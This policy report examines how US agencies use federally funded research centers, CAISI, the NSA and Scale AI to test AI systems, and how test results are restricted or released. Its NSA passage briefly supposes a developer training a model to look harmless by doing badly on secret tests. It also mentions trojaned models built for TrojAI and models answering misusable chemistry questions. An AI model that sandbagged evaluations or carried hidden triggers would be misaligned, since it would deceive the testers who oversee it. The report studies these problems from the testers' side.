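Companies have less reason than these centers to work on one subject for decades. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the Reagan Institute's report, said that private investors would probably not fund a 20-year research project, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). An agency can keep its own experts for decades, but it loses a great deal of knowledge when many of them leave in one year.

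Part of this advantage comes from the long contract rather than the center, because a company with a 30-year agreement would also learn the radar. The Energy Department, which sponsors 16 FFRDCs, has tried changing operators. It reported in 2009 that the new contractors had in most cases performed no better than the old ones, but it did not find that the changes did much harm.

A laboratory's long experience helps less when the system it tests is new to everyone. A company may replace a language model within months, and a nonprofit that tests such models every week could easily know more about them than a laboratory with 70 years of radar work. Familiarity can also compromise a tester, as one critic alleged of Lincoln Laboratory's review of TRW's software.

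### Contracts without competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers bid, but it exempts FFRDCs, so a sponsor can add an AI test to its existing agreement as a new task. This avoids the delay of a new competition. The Energy Department estimated in 2009 that choosing an operator for one of its laboratories took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. Contracting for a single AI test would take much less work, but even a six-month delay could leave testers with an outdated model.

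Agencies can also move quickly without an FFRDC or UARC, although they may find it easier to use one they already have under contract. In fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon awarded $17.7 billion through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules, according to the Ronald Reagan Institute. CAISI has used research agreements to work with a company and a nonprofit.

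Without competing bids, an agency also has trouble telling whether it is paying too much or getting poor work. Measuring performance carefully could make up for this, but GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of the FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on how well the department's centers performed. In 2024, GAO found similar weaknesses at the Department of Homeland Security, which sponsors centers run by MITRE and RAND. The department relied on incomplete surveys of the offices that used its centers and did not fully analyze the offices' written comments.

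### Computers and test sites

Computing is probably the weakest of the six reasons. Any well-funded company or agency could buy or rent a cluster as large as MITRE's. Testers also don't always need to own the computers to test a commercial model. Michael (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, told Congress that the department had made leading companies' language models available to three million personnel on its network for controlled unclassified information. Testers with access to that network could try the models there.

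Some government laboratories have trouble running AI. Those on military bases may lack the stable electricity it needs or the bandwidth to share large data sets, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years*. The armed services' laboratory buildings are more than 45 years old on average, but contractor-run centers can be just as old. The Energy Department's national laboratories, nearly all of them FFRDCs, average 46 years.

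Physical test sites are harder to replace than computing hardware. The Professional Services Council acknowledged that FFRDCs maintain laboratories and specialized test facilities beyond those available to the government and its for-profit contractors. But the government has rare sites too. The Army has a chamber at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland where the temperature can fall to about −40°F, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*. To check whether an armed robot's cameras still work in extreme cold, testers would need a chamber like that more than another computing cluster.

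### The case for giving the work to industry

Critics have argued for decades that agencies use the centers too much. According to Gallo, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, wrote in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the FFRDCs' work was "not justified" and did not serve the Pentagon's long-term interests. The Professional Services Council argued in 2012 that companies were at least as good as the centers at systems engineering.

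The council's members would gain from any work the centers lost, so its judgment of the centers' abilities needs independent support. The Defense Business Board provided some support in 2016, although its members also came from business. The board was unsure how rigorously the Pentagon divided the capped staff time among its centers, and it recommended that independent experts review each center in depth every seven to ten years.

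The criticism fits some hosts better than others. Four of MITRE's six centers do systems engineering, and many consulting firms could do some of that work, such as helping an agency write requirements for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Far fewer firms could have made thousands of sabotaged models for TrojAI without also having a detector of their own to sell.

All three critiques also predate modern language models. Companies have since built the most capable AI systems, which strengthens the case that industry has the skill. This also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, because the companies that know most about frontier models often sell them.

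In March 2026, the Ronald Reagan Institute called for a new review of the Pentagon's laboratories, FFRDCs and UARCs. It wants Congress to direct a Pentagon advisory board to identify the work that only government needs and private investors neglect, and to recommend which activities to merge, restructure or move to companies. Snelgrove told Defense One that the purpose was to stop laboratories from duplicating industry's work or competing with it.

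Many of the institute's advisers have a stake in the answer, including executives of Anduril, Palantir and Boeing and several investors in defense companies. An MIT official and a representative of the Association of American Universities are also advisers, but the executives and investors clearly outnumber them.

Such a review probably threatens testing less than other work. "You always need independent experts. You always need tests and evaluation," Snelgrove said. A center that builds its own drone software would be at greater risk than one that checks a company's software.

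### The Pentagon's own review

By then the Pentagon had begun a review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in January 2026, and Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, led the 90-day study. His team identified almost 90 research organizations, collected more than 200 data submissions and visited 30 sites. According to DefenseScoop, the sites included 33% of the UARCs and 30% of the FFRDCs. By Gallo's counts of 15 UARCs and ten defense FFRDCs, that would be about five UARCs and three FFRDCs.

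In the report, released on June 24, Jewell's team wrote that the evidence "does not support consolidating or eliminating institutions" and that most overlap between them came from the needs of their missions. They blamed the problems on the system around the laboratories, including how money reaches them and who makes decisions. Their 14 recommendations include a protected fund of almost $5 billion over five years for research buildings and a searchable list of test facilities.

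This is useful evidence against closing centers, but it comes from an interested party. Jewell's office belongs to the Pentagon organization that sponsors three of the hosts' centers. An outside panel convened by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies also contributed, and the reviewers were critical of the department's management.

Their conclusion on overlap is harder to accept in full. They noted that organizations might label the same technical field "Human-Machine Teaming", "Autonomy and Teaming" or "AI Agent Development", so nobody could judge the work from its title. Ninety days was a short time to examine the actual work of almost 90 organizations. The finding also seems mainly to concern whether laboratories duplicate each other's work, while the Reagan Institute asked whether they duplicate the work of companies.

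The reviewers found that the designated in-house laboratories, which Congress singles out for special treatment, had lost about 14% of their staff. They attributed this to the hiring freeze, a lapse in federal funding, a program that encouraged employees to resign, and limits on the laboratories' use of their special powers. They wrote that much of the loss was "indiscriminate" and that laboratory directors had no say in it.

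The 14% figure covers every field, so it does not show how many AI testers left. Nor does it show that the centers would do a better job than the people who remain. But the departures make the centers harder to replace for now, because the Pentagon's own laboratories would have to hire replacements for the people they lost before they could test more AI.

### Frontier models: CAISI keeps the lead

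The government has instead largely led the testing of frontier models itself. The main civilian tester is the Commerce Department center long known as CAISI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST, its parent institute.

The center's name has since changed again. Its official NIST web page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so the double S in recent headlines is correct. The change fits an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports that NASA was also racing to carry out the order.

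CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safety rules weakened or removed. This solves a problem that RAND's teams had in 2023, when one chatbot's refusals made it hard to know how much it could have helped. These versions are more dangerous than the companies' products, so handing them over requires trust in the tester. Five developers have agreed to pre-release testing, which suggests that an agency can earn the kind of trust said to require a special center.

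The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI's mandate is to lead *unclassified* evaluations and to work with other departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. Specialists from across the government can take part in its evaluations and give advice through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The May announcement, CAISI's description of its duties and its published list of results do not name MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory, APL, SEI, RAND or any other FFRDC or UARC as a tester of frontier models. MITRE's measurements of cyber skill and RAND's biological studies were separate from CAISI's testing.

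Other FFRDCs are most likely to take part through the Energy Department, one of the departments with which CAISI coordinates its evaluations. The department's national laboratories have long experience with nuclear and chemical hazards, and some of the experts it sends to joint evaluations could well be laboratory staff.

CAISI's weakness is its small size, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. NIST awarded MITRE $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget, for two new AI centers. The government hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April 2026, and the next left after a few months. The head of NIST was running CAISI in November.

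Control has also been moving toward the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the testers more influence and perhaps more money, but would not by itself add staff.

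NIST is building other tests of its own, including a program that grades models in selected areas on data available only through the program (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). CAISI has also agreed to help GSA, the central purchasing agency, evaluate AI when the government buys it. For routine comparisons like these, an agency with good data and a few engineers may not need an outside center.

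### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's benchmark

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, is responsible for the most secret tests of frontier models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order has the NSA lead work on a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House's technology and cyber advisers, the Defense Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to help.

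Officials first use the benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber skills make it a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine them before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The NSA might, for example, give a model a copy of a military network and record how many stages of an attack it completes without help. The agency would have good reason to keep such a test secret, because the tasks could reveal weaknesses in real networks, and a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well on them, or to look harmless by doing badly.

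An intelligence agency has advantages over any contractor, including cleared staff and direct knowledge of real attacks. But the order does not settle who will do the technical work, and it provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order leaves unclear the resources and proper roles of the organizations involved in developing the benchmark.

No FFRDC or UARC has a role in the public accounts of the order, but the NSA could ask an FFRDC for help without announcing it. MITRE would be a natural choice because its OCCULT team has already built a simulated network for measuring how AI models attack.

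Later announcements have not supplied the missing details. The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final, but did not release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director confirmed the agency's key role but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

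Developers may also be more nervous about testing by the government than by an outside center. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company could reasonably fear that a bad result on a voluntary test would lead to a similar order, and decline to volunteer. An FFRDC cannot order a company to withdraw a product, but it must disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The company would therefore gain real protection only if the sponsor had agreed beforehand on how it would use the results.

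### Scale AI as a commercial alternative

CAISI has worked with a company on at least one test. In February 2025, it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for governments and businesses. Their first joint product, DualChem, appeared on October 28, 2026, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how it works.

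DualChem has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because either a legitimate chemist or an attacker might ask them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on it.

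Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that score is about four points either way, so the test can distinguish a leading model from an average one, but not two leading models that are a point or two apart.

More worryingly, the models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from experts' ratings, and the models usually answered even when they identified the information as open to misuse. Scale's researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

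The results do not show how much the models would help a real attacker. Measuring that requires comparing people who have AI with people who do not, as RAND did in 2023. The government is also drafting guidance for measuring this help, and CAISSI asked for comments on the draft on November 24, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

DualChem is good evidence that a company can write a serious test of a sensitive subject, but weaker evidence that companies are faster, since the partnership took 20 months from its announcement to produce its first benchmark. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about, and that officials should analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

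Scale AI works for private clients as well as the government, and no rule like the one for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) automatically keeps it from doing other business with the companies whose models it grades. Before relying on Scale's tests, an agency should find out which of those companies are also its customers.

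## What reaches the public and what does not

Scale AI published the scores from DualChem but kept the questions private. In defense work at the five hosts, the method tends to appear in an open report while the scores stay restricted. A center needs approval from the office that paid for the report, and often from a company too, before it can release a report on a defense system to outsiders.

### From notebook to open report

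If a center tests a company's vehicle-recognition software for the Army and finds that it misses half of all trucks in snow, the researchers' draft report carries a temporary marking until officials have reviewed it. Two sets of rules apply to the draft. The Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023) covers technical information from research the department funds, with a few exceptions such as cryptography. Individual sponsors add their own rules, such as the U.S. Army's *AR 5-21 RAND Arroyo Center* (2018), which governs the RAND center that works for the Army.

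Officials first check whether the finding is classified or counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI). To see whether it is classified, they compare the draft with the program's security classification guide, which lists the facts officials have decided to keep secret. The snow result could well be on that list, because an enemy who knew about it would move trucks during snowstorms.

A company's secrets may also be kept from the public. Under the Army's rules, RAND must get the owner's permission before releasing any proprietary material. Defense centers have had trouble even getting permission to read such material. GAO describes a pilot program meant to spare them from asking hundreds of contractors for access to information they needed for research. By September 2019, six centers had enrolled 33 projects in the pilot, of which 11 were complete and 11 had left the program.

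The office that sponsored the work then assigns a distribution statement. If the office wants to release the report publicly, the draft also goes to the Pentagon's prepublication office or to public affairs staff in the relevant part of the department. This review has long covered policy as well as security, according to the Department of Defense's *DODI 5230.29* (1996). For RAND's Army studies, the sponsor has 30 days to check the classification and the facts, and the Army's chief of public affairs clears the final report.

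*The AI Assurance Landscape*, a MITRE checklist of assurance needs by Ward and colleagues, is one document that reached the public. Every page is marked "Approved for Public Release", followed by the case number 24-2962. MITRE can use the number to find the file if anyone questions the release decision. If the numbers run in order from January, MITRE had opened nearly 3,000 cases by September 2024. Readers cannot tell from the number who approved the document or whether reviewers cut anything.

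The Defense Department exempts unclassified fundamental research from the review. This mainly means basic research and applied research on a university campus. The exemption does not cover work likely to reveal how well a military system performs. These rules alone would make methods easier to publish than results. A mathematician could send a new way to measure a classifier's errors straight to a journal, for example, but the results of applying it to an Army drone would first need review.

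### Six distribution statements

The table lists the audience for each statement and whether a researcher at a second center, such as APL or MITRE, could read the report.

| Statement | Who may receive the report | Could a second center read it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone | Yes |
| B | Employees of the federal executive branch | Only with special permission |
| C | The same employees, and government contractors who need it for a contract | Yes, if a contract requires it |
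| D | Defense Department employees, and defense contractors who need it for a contract | Yes, if a defense contract requires it |
| E | Defense Department employees | Only with special permission |
| F | Only those whom the controlling office or a higher authority approves | Only with special permission |

The controlling office, usually the defense office that sponsored the work, chooses the distribution statement. The department treats this as a decision only the government can make, so the center cannot choose statement A itself. The statement remains in force until the controlling office changes it. Declassifying a report does not by itself make it public, because officials treat a declassified report without a distribution statement as if it carried statement E.

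Statement A cannot be used for test results that could give a manufacturer an unfair advantage or disadvantage, or for information about vulnerabilities in military capabilities or critical infrastructure that is not already public. Both kinds of information matter a great deal in AI testing, and the snow result could fall under both.

The test-results category normally allows only statements B, E and F, all of which exclude contractors unless the controlling office makes an exception. FFRDC and UARC staff are contractors, so a center asked to test the next version of the software might not be able to see the first center's results. The rule is meant to treat manufacturers fairly, but it can keep a product's faults from the people best placed to check whether the manufacturer has fixed them.

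The department also bars offices from using these markings to keep information from Congress, or from a federal, state or local agency that needs it for official purposes. The distribution rules do not by themselves justify withholding unclassified evaluations of how well military equipment performs. An office needs another legal ground, such as an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act.

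When someone asks for a report marked with statement F, the controlling office has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the report may go to other parts of the Defense Department under statement E, but not to the public.

### What an author can do about a refusal

An author can appeal a refusal based on the distribution rules, but the Pentagon's director of administration and management processes the appeal, so the decision stays within the department. The author can also try to remove the reason for the refusal by moving classified or controlled material to a separate annex, which the department encourages so that the main report can circulate more widely. The department also encourages authors to write titles and abstracts that anyone can read. For the Army's software, the open report might explain how the researchers tested it in bad weather, with the scores in the annex.

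RAND's Army researchers have firmer protection. The U.S. Army allows a sponsor to refuse public release of a report only if it contains classified, proprietary or sensitive information, or factual errors that RAND has not corrected. A sponsor may not refuse because the report criticizes the Army or disagrees with its leaders.

This rule has two weak points. The regulation does not define "sensitive", so a nervous official could interpret the word broadly. It also does not provide for automatic release if a sponsor misses the 30-day deadline, so a sponsor can delay a report by doing nothing.

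### RAND's delayed study of Iraq

The Army had a similar rule when it held back a RAND study of planning for postwar Iraq. RAND began the study at the Army's request soon after the March 2003 invasion, and two Army staff offices sponsored it. RAND dates the final draft to October 2004 in the preface to the published book, *After Saddam*, but The New York Times' *Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning* (2008) reported that RAND submitted the study in the summer of 2005, after 18 months of research. The draft may have gone through further review between those dates.

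RAND prepared secret and unclassified versions of its report, hoping the unclassified one would inform public debate. The researchers criticized nearly every organization involved in the planning, including the White House, the Defense Department, the State Department and the military command that ran the war.

The Army did not publish the study. Timothy Muchmore, a civilian Army official, told the Times that it went too far beyond matters directly involving the Army. Talking Points Memo's *Today's Must Read* quotes an Army statement that some findings were outside its purview and "therefore of limited value". A Pentagon official who asked not to be named told the Times that Army leaders withheld it to avoid more friction with Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

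The second explanation is plausible for 2005 but incomplete, because Rumsfeld left office in December 2006 and the Army withheld the study for another year and a half. Perhaps nobody reconsidered the decision. Neither explanation involves protecting secrets. According to The New York Times, officials were not supposed to censor analysis or block material critical of the Army under Army rules at the time.

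The newspaper obtained a draft and published its story on February 11, 2008. RAND released *After Saddam* on June 30, according to Small Wars Journal. The Center for Public Integrity credits media reports and pressure from Congress for the release. The book was one of eight volumes from the project. When it appeared, six of the others were not available to the public, including one by the same seven authors on the same subject.

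The study's publication is better documented than any reform of the rules. The Army issued a major revision of its RAND regulation in 2012, but the revision's list of main changes does not mention the release of reports, and the current ban on suppressing criticism closely resembles the one that officials ignored.

In this case, RAND had already separated the secret material from the rest, but that did not satisfy the Army, which objected to the unclassified conclusions. A center that tested an AI system for the Army and traced the system's failures to another agency's bad data could meet the same objection.

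### What the five hosts publish

If release rules favor methods over results, most of the hosts' public work on AI should be on methods. The table compares what the hosts have published. A dash means the sample described below contains no example.

| Host | Methods and frameworks | Software | Benchmarks | Results on named systems | Failures in deployed government systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
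| MITRE | Assurance method, checklist of needs, ATLAS | Code for ALUE | ALUE, OCCULT | OCCULT scores for commercial models | – |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Article on AI test technologies | MAITE, rAI Toolbox | – | – | – |
| APL | Guidance on preparing data | – | TrojAI, with other testers | Scores for research teams' trojan detectors | – |
| SEI | Guidebook on autonomous weapons, advice on cyber evaluations | – | TrojAI, with other testers | CERT/CC notices about chatbots | – |
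| RAND | Study of automatic grading | – | Tasks using biology software | Two studies of named commercial models | – |

The sample is 21 public works on AI testing that the hosts wrote or helped write. It counts each project once and excludes press releases and policy papers. Fourteen of the works mainly offer methods, software or benchmarks. Five report how named commercial AI products behaved. The other two are RAND experiments on how much AI helps people attempting attacks. None reports a failure in a named AI system that a government agency was using.

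MITRE's pilot on identity checks came closest, but its public account does not identify the products or say where they were in use.

The hosts publish methods far more often than results on government systems, by 14 to none. The gap is much smaller for commercial systems, many of which were in wide use when the researchers tested them. Whether a system is in service therefore seems to matter less than who would have to approve the report. MITRE paid for OCCULT with its own money, and donors paid for RAND's test of seven models on biology software. CERT/CC can publish a notice without a sponsor's approval.

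The count has serious limits. The 21 works are not a random sample, because web searches favor well-publicized projects. Even if they were, finding no reports of government failures among them would be consistent with such reports making up as much as 13% of the hosts' public work on AI testing.

No one outside the government knows how many deployed systems the centers have tested. Agencies may be suppressing many bad results, or they may rarely ask the centers to test systems already in use. Failures can also become public in other ways, as when GAO described the faulty sensor in the 1997 missile-defense flight. The figures are therefore weak evidence of the centers' findings, though they are good evidence of what the public can find.

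### The archive for defense reports

Other government offices can still use restricted reports if they can find them. The main archive is the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), founded in 1945. It holds both restricted and public reports, and automatically assigns statement E to any that arrive without a distribution statement. Under the Army's rules, RAND's final reports go there after clearance.

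GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) examined the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers, which started about 600 research projects a year for the department between fiscal years 2013 and 2017. GAO found that neither the department nor the centers' primary sponsors tracked whether anyone carried out the recommendations in the centers' reports. It did not assess how well the centers shared those reports through the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC).

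RAND's Project Air Force had tracked its own recommendations since 2015. The Navy was building a database of reports from its study center, partly so that offices would not request the same study twice. This suggests that Navy offices could not easily find out what others had already commissioned, even though the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) had existed for more than 70 years.

Some officials cautioned that recommendations are a poor measure of a study's value, because a good study may help an office understand a problem without recommending anything. That is a fair point about how to judge the centers, but a list of their findings is still needed. If a center warns that a program fails in snow, someone should be able to check three years later whether the developers fixed the problem.

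Even auditors cannot publish everything they select. GAO chose 25 projects to examine and dropped three of them, two because they were classified.

On August 4, 2025, the Department of Defense's *Rationalization and Transformation of the Defense Technical Information Center* (2025) ordered the archive's staff reduced to 40 civilian positions, including the administrator. The archive had 193 employees in September 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025), so this was a cut of nearly 80%. The order also called for a review of all the archive's contractors. Employees losing their jobs were to receive notice by August 25.

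Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued in the order that the archive's organization was unfocused and its outdated information system could not take advantage of AI. He expected to save more than $25 million a year and called for an "AI-first" transformation. A Pentagon spokesman said the change would remove duplicated functions and return the center to its legal duty of running a library of technical information.

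Better search could help a great deal because defense organizations may label the same AI work differently. A search program that matched related labels could find an old test that a keyword search would miss.

But software cannot find a report that nobody has filed, and it may mishandle one with the wrong marking. Someone has to track down missing documents, correct errors and record controlling offices' decisions about who may read what. Forty people may be enough for this work if much of the old work was unnecessary, but the order contains no estimate of the workload. It also does not relax any restriction on who may read a report, so even an excellent new search system would not by itself make more test results public.

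### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The best reason for secrecy is to keep developers from training their models on the test questions. Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a subject without having seen them, but its developer has trained it on the answers to a fifth of the test. It will get that fifth right and half of the rest, scoring 60% instead of 50%. An agency could buy the wrong product because of those ten points. TrojAI's testers likewise had good reason to keep their official test models on a closed server.

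Some methods are also dangerous to publish. RAND withheld the attack plans from its 2023 biological experiment, but readers lost little because they could still see the scores and how the judges reached them. Withholding a jailbreak's exact wording, or the paint pattern that hides a tank from a drone, is just as easy to defend until the flaw is fixed.

Neither argument justifies withholding everything about a test. A program office that keeps its questions secret can still publish the number of questions, the model's version and the score. Even an overall score may help an adversary if the system is a weapon, but that risk is much smaller for software that sorts benefit claims.

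The harm from secrecy is harder to see because the people affected do not know what they are missing. Suppose five offices each run the same program 60 times without a failure. Each office can be 95% confident that the program fails in less than about 5% of uses. Pooling their 300 trials would lower that limit to about 1%, provided they tested the same version under similar conditions, but they cannot do this if they cannot see each other's results. If one office finds a failure, the other four may go on using the program without knowing about it.

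Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test to find its mistakes. When an agency both chooses an AI system and controls access to its test results, the public has to take the agency's word that it chose well. This matters most for systems that affect people who did not choose them, such as travelers whose identity documents a machine rejects.

### Between full release and secrecy

Agencies could reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. The simplest step is to publish a summary with enough detail for readers to judge the result. For the Army's software, the summary might give the version, the number of test pictures, the broad test conditions and a range for the error rate, and note that an annex contains the exact results. If even that would help an enemy, the Army could at least disclose that a center had tested the software, and when. In the public account of its identity-check pilot,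 MITRE warns buyers about a type of failure, but the account would be much more useful with error rates.

Cleared outside reviewers can read the restricted report, check what its summary leaves out, rerun some of the calculations and publish a short judgment. Brendan Godfrey's investigation of the Lincoln review showed how much such access can settle. But a clearance is not enough if the office under review can refuse access, as MIT's investigators found.

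Delay is often better than permanent secrecy. NIST releases many of TrojAI's test models after a delay, and a defense office could likewise release an AI product's test results once the supplier has fixed the flaws or the military has retired the version tested. Controlling offices must already maintain a procedure for reviewing restricted information and releasing more of it when conditions allow. A fixed review date for each test report would make this review far harder to neglect, much as CERT/CC's disclosure deadline does for flaws in commercial AI.

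Other testers could often still read a report that is closed to the public. The controlling office could choose distribution statement C or D where the rules allow, or give another center special permission to read a report marked B or E. If the report described a system failing in snow, for example, the second center would know to test the next version in snow.

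## How independent the centers are of their sponsors

The office that decides who may read a test report usually chose the test too, and it has a say in whether the center gets more work. A center can therefore be independent of the company that sells an AI system but still depend on the agency that wants to use it. An Army office that has spent three years on a drone program may want a good result as much as the manufacturer does.

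Federal rules protect the centers' independence from vendors (the companies whose products they test) fairly well, but do much less to protect their independence from sponsors.

### Protection from vendors

The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) sets the rules for defense centers. A center's parent organization must have a conflict-of-interest policy that covers the whole corporation, train staff in it every year, audit compliance and report any conflict to the sponsor. Employees who could influence findings must disclose any holding of more than $15,000 in a single company. They disclose these holdings annually, unless the center checks for conflicts project by project.

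RAND checks for conflicts of interest project by project because its researchers don't know in advance what they will work on. In its 2019 audit, GAO described one RAND employee who inherited stock during a project and sold it. RAND took another employee off a project because the employee's spouse did commercial work in the same field. Agencies rely on this protection when they assign work. The Army chose RAND's Arroyo Center for a 2016 study partly because the researchers needed to see defense planning scenarios, and seeing them would have given a company an advantage over its competitors.

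The protection is weaker for parent organizations. The Department of Defense does not normally let them work for companies, but it makes an exception for universities. To protect academic freedom, it also does not require universities to disclose activities unrelated to their centers. MIT could therefore have a research agreement with an AI company whose model Lincoln Laboratory was testing, and the department might not know unless MIT recognized and reported the conflict. The department can close a center if the university's other activities conflict with the center's public purpose.

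MITRE (2025) argues that business motives can override objectivity and that its centers are free of such motives because they are barred from competing with industry. John Weiler, who heads an information technology advisory council, has called MITRE the worst offender in blurring the line between the work of such centers and competition with industry. He told Federal News Network that in several cases MITRE did research for an agency and then bid on the implementation work. Such bids may have been legal if a part of MITRE outside its FFRDCs made them, but they would still have given MITRE a reason to recommend work that it could win.

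### Five questions about the sponsor

Nearly all of an FFRDC's money comes from the government, so no center is fully independent of its sponsor. Five questions help to locate the sponsor's influence on a particular test:

1. Who chooses the topic?
2. Who controls the data?
3. Who approves release?
4. Who decides whether to renew the center's agreement?
5. Did the center help build what it is testing?

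The fifth question matters because a sponsor has often paid to build the system as well as to test it, so a bad result would embarrass both the sponsor and the center. In the table, "research office" means the Pentagon's Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The MITRE row covers MITRE's defense center, except where the row names other work.

| Host | Topic | Data | Release | Renewal | Built what it tested? |
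|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Defense offices propose, research office approves; MITRE chose OCCULT itself | Government and vendors | Defense officials, for work the department funds | Research office | Yes for the hospital robot, no for the models in OCCULT |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Defense offices propose, research office approves | Government and vendors | Defense officials | Research office | A critic alleged a link to TRW's software |
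| SEI | Defense offices propose, research office approves; anyone may report a flaw to CERT/CC | Government and vendors | Defense officials; CERT/CC for its own notices | Research office | No for the chatbots in its notices |
| APL | Defense offices, within its core competencies | Government and vendors; in TrojAI, the testers | Defense officials, for work the department funds | Navy reviews, research office approves | It built test material for TrojAI but no competing detector |
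| RAND's defense centers | Defense offices propose, each center's sponsor approves | Government and vendors | Defense officials; the Army's grounds for refusal are limited | Each sponsor reviews, research office approves | No in its published AI tests |
| RAND's donor-funded work | RAND, within what donors will fund | RAND, but companies control access to their models | RAND | Donors | No |

Under Department of Defense rules, the office that wants the work picks the subject and writes a project description that includes a research design, a method and a schedule. The center's staff can discuss the description with the office while it is being drafted. The primary sponsor then checks that the work suits the center. A program office could order a test of its drone software in clear weather but not in snow, and the report could be accurate and still miss the software's worst problem.

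GAO found that the Department of Defense had requested about 93% of the projects its five study and analysis centers began for it between fiscal years 2013 and 2017. The centers may also do some independent research, which the sponsor knows about but does not direct.

Special access lets a center see data but not control it. In the missile-defense review, for example, Lincoln's scientists worked from data the contractor had selected. A tester who needs permission for each new data set cannot easily follow up an unexpected result. According to GAO, RAND's three defense centers accounted for 23 of the 33 projects in the pilot program meant to ease access to contractors' information. MITRE's defense center and SEI enrolled one project each, and Lincoln none.

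The Department of Defense requires each sponsoring agreement to describe how officials review work before publication, but it does not limit their reasons for blocking publication. The Army's separate rules for RAND do limit those reasons, although the Army held back RAND's Iraq study despite a similar rule. The 2010 Department of Defense plan for UARCs has no rule on publication, so the release of APL's defense work depends on its contracts and the department's general rules.

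**Renewal.** The research office must approve the results of every defense FFRDC's five-year review. For Lincoln, SEI and MITRE's defense center, the office is also the sponsor and conducts the review itself.

Contracts can give officials leverage more often than that. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) describes two contracts for MITRE's defense center, both of which can run until September 2028. The Army's, worth about $6.6 billion, has a five-year base period and one five-year option. The Air Force's, worth about $5 billion, has a one-year base period and nine one-year options, so the Air Force decides every year whether to continue it.

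Sponsors and centers depend on each other. Lincoln Laboratory worked on 636 defense projects in fiscal year 2021, and no sponsor could move all of them elsewhere quickly, so a threat to close the laboratory would be hard to believe. A sponsor could much more easily carry out a threat to order less work the next year, and it would not have to explain the reduction to anyone.

### What GAO's audits can show

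GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* examined in 1996 whether the Pentagon was doing enough to safeguard the centers' objectivity. Three later audits cover parts of that question.

In its 2019 audit, GAO found that the five defense study centers' conflict-of-interest policies met the Defense Department's requirements. GAO reviewed the policies and interviewed the centers' representatives, but it did not check whether the centers' advice was right.

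A center can follow its conflict-of-interest policy and still give biased advice, because the policy mainly screens for stock, outside jobs and family ties, not for the wish to keep the sponsor happy. Pentagon officials told GAO that a sponsor's "degree of control" over a center's business affairs can reduce the risk of organizational conflicts of interest. That may well be true of conflicts involving vendors, but the same control makes it harder for the center to disappoint the sponsor.

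Auditors could test for bias directly by taking 50 AI systems that a center had judged ready for use and comparing their failure rate in service with that of systems approved by testers who did not depend on the same sponsor. Such a study would be difficult today because the Pentagon does not track what happens to the study centers' recommendations. Reviewers also see selective evidence. When the Air Force reviewed RAND's Project Air Force in 2015, it highlighted 28 of 207 projects as examples of useful work, and RAND itself had collected the examples.

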